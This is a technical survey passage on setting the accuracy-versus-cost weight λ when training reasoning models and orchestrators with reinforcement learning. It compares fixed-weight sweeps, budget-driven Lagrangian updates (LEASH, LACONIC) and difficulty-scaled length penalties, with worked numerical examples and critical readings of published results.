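If training uses a normalised cost, λ is the penalty per token multiplied by the number of tokens in one unit of that cost. For example, if token counts are divided by a fixed maximum of 10,000, a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens gives a λ of 0.2. With a group normaliser, a conversion based on a typical group gives only a starting value for λ.

Some papers weight both accuracy and cost, in which case λ is the weight on cost divided by the weight on accuracy. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter orchestrator that can consult other models up to four times. It gives accuracy a weight of 1 − α and cost a weight of α, so λ = α/(1 − α). *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that calls one of 13 models, then uses the answer to decide whether to stop or call another. It gives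 performance a weight of α and cost a weight of 1 − α, so λ = (1 − α)/α. An α of 0.9 therefore means λ = 9 in the first paper and about 0.11 in the second.

The procedure is then as follows.

1. State the price and convert it to the units of the normalised cost.
2. Train one run with λ = 0 and others with λ at about a quarter of the price, the price itself and four times the price, changing nothing else.
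3. Plot each run's accuracy against its average cost on held-out tasks, and discard any run that another beats on both.
4. Score the remaining runs by accuracy minus the stated price times cost, and keep the highest.
5. Repeat the comparison separately for easy, medium and hard tasks to see where accuracy was lost.

The fourth step uses the stated price for every run, whatever λ the run trained with, because the price reflects what the developer wants, while λ is a training setting that may not achieve it. The table applies the procedure to the running case, assuming that half the questions are easy and that training finds the best policy for each λ.

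| Training λ per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Score at a price of 0.02 | Score at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.026 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 2,000 | 0.785 | 0.625 |
| 0.026 to 0.205 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1,025 | 0.780 | 0.698 |
| Above 0.205 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 50 | 0.599 | 0.595 |

Splitting the results by difficulty shows that the first loss of accuracy comes entirely from easy questions and the second entirely from hard ones.

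The spacing of the weights also matters. In this example, runs at 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.2 would all produce the same policy. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *SURF* that, in general, equal changes in the weight move the best trade-off a lot in some places and hardly at all in others. Their method trains at an initial set of weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, and moves the weights to even out the gaps. A simpler version adds a run at the widest gap in the plot. The distances depend on the scale of the axes, so a developer should first rescale cost to a range comparable with accuracy.

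Zhang and colleagues' results for Router-R1 contain such a gap. When α rose from 0.6 to 0.7 (λ from 1.5 to 2.3), the cost of the calls fell from 150.0 to 32.3 in the paper's units, and exact-match accuracy fell from 38.8% to 31.8%. They report no policy between these two, where a developer might find a better compromise.

Huang and colleagues ran a much finer sweep, training one policy for each α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and plotted the policies that no other beat on both performance and cost. But only one of the 21 policies has a λ between 0 and 0.1, because equal steps in α correspond to very unequal steps in λ. A developer who gives errors a high weight would need more runs in that range.

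For large policies, 21 runs may take too much compute. The largest training run in a study of reasoning length discussed later in this section took at least 576 GPU-hours, so four runs of that size would take at least 2,300. The tasks used to choose among the runs should be separate from those used to report the final result, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

The results of a sweep depend on the training method as well as the weight. *DLER* (2025) found that the choice of optimisation algorithm affected the trade-off between accuracy and length more than the design of the penalty did. Changing the algorithm, the starting model or the training data can therefore shift the best λ, so a developer who changes any of them should repeat at least part of the sweep.

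### One coefficient, a family of models

Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) is an early example of such a sweep. Their reward for an answer of length L is

reward = r · [1 − λ · σ((L − mean) / standard deviation)]

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the correct answers to the same question, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty applies only to correct answers.

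At λ = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter gets 0.946, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.854. Every correct answer gets more than 0.8, however long it is, and a wrong answer gets 0.

The same λ sets a different penalty per token for each question. Near the average length, the penalty is about λ divided by four times the standard deviation of the question's answer lengths. At λ = 0.2, this is 0.1 per thousand tokens when the standard deviation is 500 tokens, but 0.0125 when it is 4,000. Questions whose answers vary widely in length, as long competition solutions often do, therefore get a lower penalty per token. This protects long reasoning, but a developer cannot calculate λ directly from a chosen penalty per token.

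Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy at any λ below 1, under the idealised assumption that every question has a correct response the model can learn to produce every time. The guarantee fails if the model can only raise its chance of being right. In the running case, this happens with the easy question if the quick answer is one standard deviation shorter than average and the long one is one standard deviation longer. At λ = 0.2, the quick answer then has an expected reward of 0.90 × 0.946 = 0.85 and the long one has 0.95 × 0.854 = 0.81, so training favours the quick answer even though it is less accurate.

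They trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 3,200 mathematics problems, with λ at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each run took about 20 hours, and the larger model used eight GPUs. Each value of λ produced a model with a different trade-off between response length and accuracy. For the 7B model, λ = 0.1 cut responses on MATH500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one point. On AIME 2024, λ = 0.2 cut them from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points.

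Those figures are relative to the original model, but reinforcement learning with λ = 0 also shortened responses on both benchmarks, so the λ = 0 run is the better baseline for judging the penalty. Compared with that run, λ = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024. One fixed weight can therefore shorten responses to easy questions by a much larger percentage than responses to hard ones.

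At λ = 0.4, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more than at the other settings. Arora and Zanette suggest that the model could not adapt to the change so quickly. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a step that can cancel λ. Their λ does not set a particular length, so a developer who needs answers of about 2,000 tokens has to find the right λ by trial.

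### One value does not suit every task

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares each correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, and multiplies the resulting penalty by the share of correct answers in the group. The paper tests weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy on MATH500 to 86.5%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell with each increase, from 24.9% at 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5. Token use fell on both benchmarks as the weight rose. The best weight for accuracy differed between the two benchmarks, even though the method already reduces the penalty on difficult questions.

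The AIME result is weak evidence on its own. With 30 questions and 16 attempts at each, 1.8 points is about nine attempts out of 480. In the paper's main results, the same method scored 26.5% with one starting model and 29.8% with the other. Both scores are above the best in the sweep, so differences between runs may be as large as the effect of the weight.

A separate test in the paper shows a larger difference. When Peng and colleagues removed the adjustment for difficulty, the model used 6% fewer tokens on both MATH and the harder AIME 2025 benchmark. Its accuracy hardly changed on MATH (86.3% instead of 86.2%) but fell from 26.5% to 21.9% on AIME 2025.

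With an ordinary linear penalty, Peng and colleagues' DeepSeek model scored 1.7 points lower on AIME 2025 than it did when trained without a penalty. It scored 9.0 points lower on the easier GSM8K, where its answers shrank from 1,921 tokens to 421. This does not fit so well with their conclusion that a static penalty mainly damages hard problems. The two runs used different algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole loss, but developers still have a reason to check easy tasks as carefully as hard ones.

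*ExpThink* (2026) shows that an extreme setting can sharply reduce accuracy. It varies the reward for a correct answer that is too long. When that reward was 0, the same as for a wrong answer, a 1.5B model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. Accuracy fell to 7.92% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, far below the original model. Raising the reward to 0.3 recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

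At 0.7, accuracy on most benchmarks was 2 to 7 points higher than at the paper's chosen setting, but responses were over 50% longer. The paper calls this impractical under standard compute budgets, but that depends on how much accuracy a token is worth. If the average response grew from 4,000 tokens to 6,000 and accuracy rose by four points, the weaker penalty would be worthwhile as long as a thousand tokens were worth less than two points of accuracy.

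Without a stated price, a developer can lower λ until accuracy stops improving. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used this approach. At a penalty strength of 1.0, responses became much shorter, but accuracy was only slightly higher than the original model's. As the strength fell, length grew steadily, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. The paper used 0.33, near the start of the plateau. This rule puts accuracy first, but the chosen weight depends on the validation set, because accuracy levels off at a different point for each set of tasks.

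### When a larger weight gives longer answers

The results of a sweep may also follow no clear order as the weight changes. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model partly on truncated versions of its own reasoning, so that it sees examples of stopping early. Their reward is a weighted sum of an accuracy score and a brevity score, and only correct answers can earn the brevity score. The table orders their runs by the ratio of the two weights, which plays the role of λ. Accuracy and token counts are averages over five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5B model.

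| Weight on brevity | Weight on accuracy | Ratio | Accuracy, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 62.4 | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 61.8 | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 63.3 | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 60.3 | 4,482 |

The original model averaged 4,765 tokens. A ratio of 1.11 gave the shortest answers and the highest accuracy, but at 1.50 the answers were 65% longer. Han and colleagues argue that when brevity has less weight than accuracy, the model writes more because doing so makes the accuracy reward more likely. When brevity has more weight, they argue, accuracy still dominates because its score is either 0 or 1, while the brevity score is continuous and covers a smaller range.

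The results and the reward formula contradict this account. The best run also weights brevity more than accuracy, so the second explanation should apply to it too. Under the first explanation, answers should be longest when brevity has no weight, but they were shorter in that run than in the run with a ratio of 0.67. With the paper's settings, the brevity score ranges from 0.05 for the longest correct answer to 1.19 for the shortest. This spread of 1.14 is wider than the accuracy score's, and the weight of 1.5 in the last run increases it to 1.71.

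Variation between runs is a simpler possible explanation. Han and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no measure of spread, and each run lasted only 100 steps. A developer should repeat the runs on either side of the apparent optimum with different random seeds before concluding that a larger weight lengthens answers.

### The best length for one answer and for a vote

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) ran the most systematic sweep, in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and also trained the DeepSeek model on programming. For the DeepSeek model on mathematics, they varied the strength of three methods, including Arora and Zanette's penalty. In the other settings, they used only ALP, whose charge per token rises with the model's success rate on the question.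 Within each setting, every run had the same number of training steps. They tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks and two main programming benchmarks.

In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best penalised model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The penalised model is better however much a developer values saving compute. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy should therefore include some positive weights in the sweep.

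The pattern has exceptions. With Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalised result. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for both Qwen models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, although that model did best at a moderate length on the previous year's competition. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is hard enough that the best answer length is greater than any they trained for.

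They also used the DeepSeek model to rule out two simpler explanations. Strong penalties still lowered accuracy when every run had the same computing time, so the drop was not just due to the short-answer runs training on too few tokens. Accuracy also still fell at the longest answer lengths after they doubled the answer limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so cut-off answers did not cause that decline.

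To find the cause, they sampled 16 or 64 answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct on a growing share of questions as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of individual samples had levelled off or begun to fall. Individual accuracy didn't keep rising because longer reasoning also made more samples differ from the most common answer.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a short-reasoning model gives the right answer 90% of the time on 60% of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A long-reasoning model gives the right answer 65% of the time on 75% of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Suppose that on the questions that either model gets right only 10% of the time, some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

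| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 58% | 51% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 60% | 75% |

The short-reasoning model is the better choice for a system that samples once, because it uses less compute and is more accurate, but the long-reasoning model may do better if the system samples many times and takes a vote. Developers should therefore measure accuracy in the sweep using the same sampling method as the finished system. Choosing λ by single-sample accuracy could make it too large for a system that votes.

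The gain from voting must also be worth the extra tokens. If 16 samples are enough to identify the most common answer, voting with the long-reasoning model takes 48,000 tokens. Compared with one short answer, it gains 17 points for 47,000 extra tokens, which is worthwhile only if the trade-off weight is below about 0.0036 per thousand tokens. Voting makes more sense when the main concern is waiting time because, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) notes, votes that run in parallel take roughly as long as one.

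With only three or five samples, a vote often misses the most common answer, so its accuracy may lie between the two rows of the table. The method also requires a program that can tell whether two answers match. Nohara and colleagues grouped mathematics samples by their final answer and programs by their output on test inputs, but no such check exists for an essay or a report.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

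Even a perfect sweep over trade-off weights can miss a useful policy. Suppose an orchestrator can handle a task in three ways, which use 1, 2 and 3 units of compute and have success rates of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.80.

| λ per unit | Cost 1, accuracy 0.60 | Cost 2, accuracy 0.66 | Cost 3, accuracy 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

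The middle option beats the low-compute option only if λ is below 0.06, and the high-compute option only if λ is above 0.14. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the middle option is never the best choice. As λ rises past 0.10, the best choice switches directly from the high-compute option to the low-compute one.

On a plot of accuracy against cost, a straight line from the lowest-cost option to the highest-cost one passes through 0.70 at a cost of 2, and the middle option lies below it. A fixed weight never selects an option below such a line. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) showed this on an artificial problem where all the compromises lay on the side of the line that a fixed weight misses. In 100 runs, linear weighting found only the extremes.

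A mixture of policies can fill the gap. If the orchestrator randomly picks the lowest-compute option for half its tasks and the highest-compute option for the other half, it uses 2 units on average and succeeds 70% of the time. This beats the middle option by four percentage points with the same average compute. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) states that, in general, linear weighting reaches only part of the set of best trade-offs, but randomised policies close the gaps. Jiang and colleagues show that every trade-off can be the best one for some weight if training penalises departures from a reference policy, because the best policy then changes smoothly with the weight. Their proof assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a trained network can only approximate.

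Without such a penalty, the developer still cannot use λ to set the proportions of the mixture. At λ = 0.10, every mixture of the two options has the same return, and at any other value one option is strictly better. The developer has to set the proportions with a budget instead. For an average budget of 1.5 units, three-quarters of tasks should go to the low-compute option and one quarter to the high-compute option, for a success rate of 65%. An orchestrator that can judge difficulty should do better by sending the harder tasks to the high-compute option.

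A budget on average cost suits a developer who has a fixed sum to spend on many tasks. It also implies what economists call a shadow price. In the example, each extra unit in the budget raises accuracy by 0.10, which is the λ at which the two options tie. Zellinger and Thomson prove that setting prices and setting budgets lead to the same solutions under certain regularity conditions. The three options meet these conditions only if mixtures are available.

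A mixture does not help when the limit applies to each task separately, as with a deadline or a maximum context length. Half the tasks in the mixture use 3 units, so a limit of 2 per task rules it out, and the middle option becomes the best choice. The developer then needs a hard limit during training. *DLER* trains reasoning models this way, cutting off responses at a set length and using no other length penalty.

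## Adjusting the weight during training

A sweep compares finished models, but a λ that suits the finished model can be wrong earlier in training, because the gain from reasoning depends on how well the model reasons. In the running case at λ = 0.1, reasoning about the hard question raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.70, a gain of 0.40, and the break-even gain is 0.195. If reasoning early in training raises the chance only to 0.40, the gain of 0.10 is below break-even and the updates favour answering at once. The model then stops producing the long attempts from which it could have learned to reach 0.70.

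A fixed λ doesn't keep response length constant. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) cites reports that responses often lengthen early in reinforcement learning and shorten later, so a weight that produces 2,000-token responses at step 100 may produce a different length at step 500. As responses shrink, redundant text tends to go first, and each further cut is more likely to remove something useful. Noise in the measured accuracy gain can then cause training to shorten responses past the break-even point.

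*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) reports that adjusting the penalty according to the model's performance cut response length by more than half at comparable accuracy and avoided the training collapse seen with a static penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), the source of the LASER-D method, argues that a length reward should change because the model's behaviour changes.

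A developer with a budget doesn't know in advance which value of λ will meet it, and adjusting λ during training can find that value. If the developer instead has a stated price per token, λ should still end up at that price, and adjustment only makes it safer to get there.

### Turning a budget into a weight

Suppose the developer wants the highest accuracy that an average of B tokens per response allows:

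maximise E[r] subject to E[L] ≤ B

Here L is the length of a response, and E is the average over training questions and rollouts. The standard method for such problems, due to Lagrange, moves the constraint into the objective:

𝓛 = E[r] − λ · (E[L]/B − 1), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, this is the basic objective with cost measured as L/B, plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The solution is the policy that maximizes 𝓛 when λ is always set to minimize it. If the average is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers 𝓛 without limit, so no over-budget policy can be the solution. If the average is under budget, the bracket is negative and 𝓛 is smallest when λ is 0. At the solution, λ can therefore be positive only if the average equals the budget, in which case λ/B is the shadow price of one token.

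Training alternates between the two. It improves the policy at the current λ, then moves λ a small step in the direction that lowers 𝓛. The slope of 𝓛 with respect to λ is −(E[L]/B − 1), which gives the update

λ ← λ + η · (average length / B − 1), but never below 0

where η is the step size. With B = 2,000, η = 0.01 and a starting λ of 0.100, two updates look like this:

| Average length | Length / B − 1 | Change in λ | New λ | Charge per 1,000 tokens |
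|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | +0.50 | +0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0525 |
| 1,800 | −0.10 | −0.001 | 0.104 | 0.0520 |

The changes to λ accumulate, so the charge can stay high long after responses have come within budget. A hundred updates at an average of 3,000 tokens would add 0.5 to λ, and it would take 500 updates at an average of 1,800 tokens to remove that increase.

Two methods from 2026, LEASH and LACONIC, use this update but change the charge on each response to

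λ · max(0, L/B − 1)

so that responses within the budget pay nothing. The change matters because the original cost rewards every further cut, however short the response already is. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, tried the original cost on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a budget of 550 tokens. Average length fell below 10 tokens and training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, as the update would predict, since λ falls when responses are far under budget. Its final benchmark accuracy was 37.18%, against 37.24% with the one-sided cost, but a run that stopped at the wrong moment would have produced a useless model.

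The update for λ still uses the average length of all responses. If half the responses take 500 tokens and half take 3,500, the average is exactly 2,000 and λ does not change. Short answers to easy questions therefore offset long answers to hard ones, although each long answer still incurs a penalty of 0.75λ.

### LEASH

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, give a correct answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. With a target length L_t, their two rules are

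reward = r − λ · max(0, L/L_t − 1), limited to between −1 and 1

λ ← λ + η · (average length / L_t − 1), limited to between 0 and 1

A wrong answer already scores −1, the lowest reward LEASH allows, so the length penalty cannot reduce it further. In effect, LEASH penalizes length only in correct answers.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 3,939 mathematics problems, leaving out those that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 always or never solved in four attempts. They compared the adjusted λ with a λ fixed at its starting value. The table shows accuracy and tokens averaged over four sets of competition problems.

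| Model and target | λ | Accuracy, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, original | None | 33.1 | 15,727 |
| Target 4,000 | Fixed at 0.1 | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| Target 4,000 | Starts at 0.1, η = 0.005 | 33.9 | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, original | None | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| Target 12,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| Target 12,000 | Starts at 0.2, η = 0.005 | 74.6 | 14,428 |
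| Target 8,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| Target 8,000 | Starts at 0.2, η = 0.05 | 70.1 | 12,042 |

Adjusting the weight improved both accuracy and length at the 4,000- and 12,000-token targets, and made almost no difference at 8,000. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed weight for each target, so a better-chosen constant might have closed the gap. On two tests outside mathematics, the fixed-weight run with the 12,000-token target scored 71.2%, against 70.4% for the adjusted run, but used 4% more tokens. Among the 1.5B models, LASER-DE, a variant of LASER-D, scored 34.6% with 7,366 tokens, so LEASH produced shorter responses but was not more accurate.

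With the 4,000-token target, λ rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Meanwhile, average training length fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target, and stayed there after the charge was nearly zero. The budget is only an upper limit, and removing the charge gives a model no direct reason to write more. Using some of the remaining 2,000 tokens might have improved accuracy.

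On the competition problems, the same model averaged 5,873 tokens, well over its target. The constraint applies to the training questions, which needed shorter responses from the start. A developer who has to meet a budget in use should therefore train on questions like the ones users will ask.

### LACONIC

LACONIC scores answers 1 or 0 and charges long wrong answers as well as long correct ones. It also puts a ceiling on λ:

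λ ≤ B / (L_max − B)

where L_max is the longest response that training allows. Without a ceiling, λ could rise until a short wrong answer scored more than a long correct one. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the ceiling is 1. Even at that value, a correct answer of 3,900 tokens pays 0.95 and keeps a score of 0.05, while a short wrong answer scores 0.

Liu and colleagues ran 300 training steps on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They also tested several fixed weights at the same budget of 1,000 tokens, a comparison that LEASH lacks. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

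| Training | Accuracy, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no charge | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| Fixed λ = 0.001, B = 1,000 | 46.8 | 3,396 |
| Fixed λ = 0.01, B = 1,000 | 45.6 | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ = 0.05, B = 1,000 | 41.5 | 1,528 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 47.1 | 1,643 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 48.3 | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3 | 2,462 |

At a budget of 1,000, LACONIC was more accurate than all three fixed weights and used fewer tokens than two of them. It scored 5.5 points higher than λ = 0.05 and used 115 more tokens. These results are the strongest evidence here for adjusting λ, though each row is a single run. The smallest fixed weight hardly changed length but scored 1.6 points below GRPO, so differences of that size may be noise.

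Plain GRPO also shortened responses by a third, because training cut every response off at about 4,000 tokens. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* warns that a short limit in training can make a model prefer shorter responses regardless of the length reward. LACONIC with B = 2,000 used 52% fewer tokens than the original model and 29% fewer than GRPO. The comparison with GRPO is the better measure of the charge's effect. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with B = 1,500, LACONIC used 40% fewer tokens than GRPO at the same accuracy. On the larger Qwen3-8B with B = 1,000, it used 46% fewer, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

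The step size had little effect, with values from 0.001 to 0.01 giving final accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Shorter rollouts made training steps 19% faster than GRPO's.

The same update could adjust the weight for an orchestrator, using the cost of a rollout instead of its length. Liu and colleagues note that the method extends to several constraints, each with its own λ. If an orchestrator had budgets of 10 cents and 60 seconds and its rollouts averaged 12 cents and 45 seconds, the weight on money would rise by 0.2η and the weight on time would fall by 0.25η. Neither paper tested an orchestrator.

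### Charging less where few attempts succeed

A single λ applies one exchange rate to every question, whereas the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, scales the charge by how often the model solves each one:

reward = r − β · L · max(p, 1/K)

K is the number of rollouts for the prompt, p is the share that were correct, and β is the weight. The floor of 1/K keeps a small charge on prompts that no rollout solved. In the formula, the penalty per token is proportional to the solve rate, although Xiang and colleagues describe the relation as inverse. The charge therefore adapts during training even though β is fixed. If a model goes from solving a prompt twice in 16 attempts to solving it 15 times, the charge per token rises 7.5-fold.

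Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, apply a similar idea near the length limit. Their training allows 16,000 tokens, and a penalty starts at 14,000:

P = (L − 14,000) / 2,000, for L between 14,000 and 16,000

A correct answer pays s · P, where s is the share of the prompt's eight rollouts that were correct. A wrong answer pays P in full, and so does any response that reaches the limit unfinished. (The general formula raises s to a power, which they set to 1.)

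The table applies both rules to an easy prompt and a hard one, assuming eight rollouts per prompt and, for ALP, an illustrative β of 0.1 per thousand tokens.

| | Easy prompt, 7 of 8 correct | Hard prompt, 1 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| ALP: charge on a 2,000-token answer | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| ALP: gain needed to justify 1,000 more tokens | 8.75 points | 1.25 points |
| Apriel-Reasoner: charge on a correct 15,000-token answer | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
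| Apriel-Reasoner: charge on a wrong 15,000-token answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ALP lowers the charge for every attempt at a hard prompt. The Apriel-Reasoner rule lowers it only for attempts that succeed, and most attempts at a hard prompt fail. If all eight responses took 15,000 tokens, the average charge would be 0.445 on both prompts. The rule does give a rare success a higher reward, with a long correct answer scoring 0.94 on the hard prompt and 0.56 on the easy one.

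Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling. They compared their rule with applying the same penalty at full strength to every response.

| Benchmark | Before training | Full penalty | Scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.8%, 10,500 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
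| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

Scaling the penalty raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, but it also increased token use by 2% on AIME and about 28% on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 10% to 22% on the six AIME problems where the full-penalty model did worst, and fell from 96% to 94% on the 19 where it did best. Part of this contrast would appear even between two equally good models, because Pardinas and colleagues sorted the problems by the full-penalty model's own results, so problems on which it did badly by chance were counted as hard.

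The results don't show that the penalty shortened the responses. The penalty is zero below 14,000 tokens, yet responses on MMLU-Pro fell from 3,500 tokens to 1,900. Pardinas and colleagues report no run without a length penalty, so the reduction may come largely from reinforcement learning under a 16,000-token limit.

ALP penalizes tokens at every response length. Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with it for 100 steps and then tested with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500, average length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646 and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, average length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The AIME comparison favors the trained model, because the limit must have cut off many of the original model's responses. Liu and colleagues measured the original model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at 38.8% with a limit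 of 32,000 tokens.

After training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's fixed correct-only penalty reached 4.57 times, though from a different starting model and training set. Peng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing their difficulty adjustment, which lowered accuracy mainly on AIME.

ALP still needs a weight, which Xiang and colleagues set to β = 10⁻⁷. Read literally, their formula charges 0.0002 for 2,000 tokens on a fully solved prompt. The formula uses one symbol for both the response length and a normalising constant, so the intended scale is uncertain, but on either reading the charge is tiny beside a correctness reward of 1. It can affect training only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B,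 reducing β tenfold lengthened responses on all three benchmarks (from 679 to 1,063 tokens on MATH-500) and slightly lowered accuracy.

### Waiting for accuracy before charging

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) applies the length penalty to only some of the prompts in each batch. At each step, its method, GRPO-λ, ranks the prompts by how many of their 16 rollouts were correct. The penalty applies to the top-ranked share, λ, which is set at 20%, or about 26 prompts in a batch of 128. Correct answers to these prompts receive Arora and Zanette's reward with a weight of 0.2, and answers to all other prompts score 1 if correct and 0 if not.

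They trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with the same penalty on every prompt. The averages cover five benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Training | Average accuracy, % | Length, % of original | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9 | 100 | 74.1 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 82.3 | 98 | 72.7 |
| Penalty on every prompt, before collapse | 81.9 | 55 | 71.9 |
| Penalty on every prompt, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5 | 10 | 32.1 |
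| GRPO-λ | 83.4 | 53 | 74.4 |

With the penalty on every prompt, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps, while GRPO-λ was still stable at 100. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to penalizing only the prompts where the model is already reliable. But GRPO-λ also penalizes only a fifth of the prompts, and they report no run that penalized a random fifth, or every prompt at a lower weight. The 100 steps also don't show whether GRPO-λ prevents the collapse or only delays it. They did observe that accuracy is hard to maintain when too large a share of prompts is penalized, and that length collapses quickly when the training questions are too simple.

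The procedure ranks prompts by success rate and penalizes compute only on the top fifth, although the paper's summary describes the penalty as switching on once the success rate is high enough. The top fifth is penalized and the rest are exempt whether the model does badly on every prompt or has mastered them all.

The lazy length penalty, from Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, ties the charge to progress over time. A response pays only if it meets three conditions:

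1. It is correct.
2. Training accuracy has entered a period of stable improvement.
3. It is longer than the shortest correct response by more than a set tolerance.

If the shortest correct response takes 1,000 tokens and the tolerance is 500, a correct response of 1,400 tokens is not penalized, but one of 2,000 tokens can be. According to Zhu and Li, an earlier version, Short-RL, switched off the penalty whenever batch accuracy dropped.

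The method reduced response length by 40% on logic puzzles while raising performance by 14 points, and by 33% on mathematics while preserving performance. Yuan and colleagues average response length over the training steps, so these figures measure the tokens saved during training, which is one of their aims, and not the length of the finished model's answers. Lee and colleagues, whose ACOER method adjusts its penalty according to accuracy, credit Short-RL with showing that applying the length penalty only to correct answers can improve stability, but note that the reason remained unexplained.

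### What the developer chooses instead of λ

None of these rules removes every setting, but they replace the hardest one to interpret with something closer to what a developer knows.

| Rule | Main choice | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (LEASH, LACONIC) | Average tokens per response | Starting λ, step size, ceiling |
| Difficulty (ALP, Apriel-Reasoner) | How the success rate scales the charge | Base weight, rollouts per prompt |
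| Timing (GRPO-λ, lazy penalty) | The accuracy condition, or the share of prompts that pay | Weight once the charge is on, tolerance |

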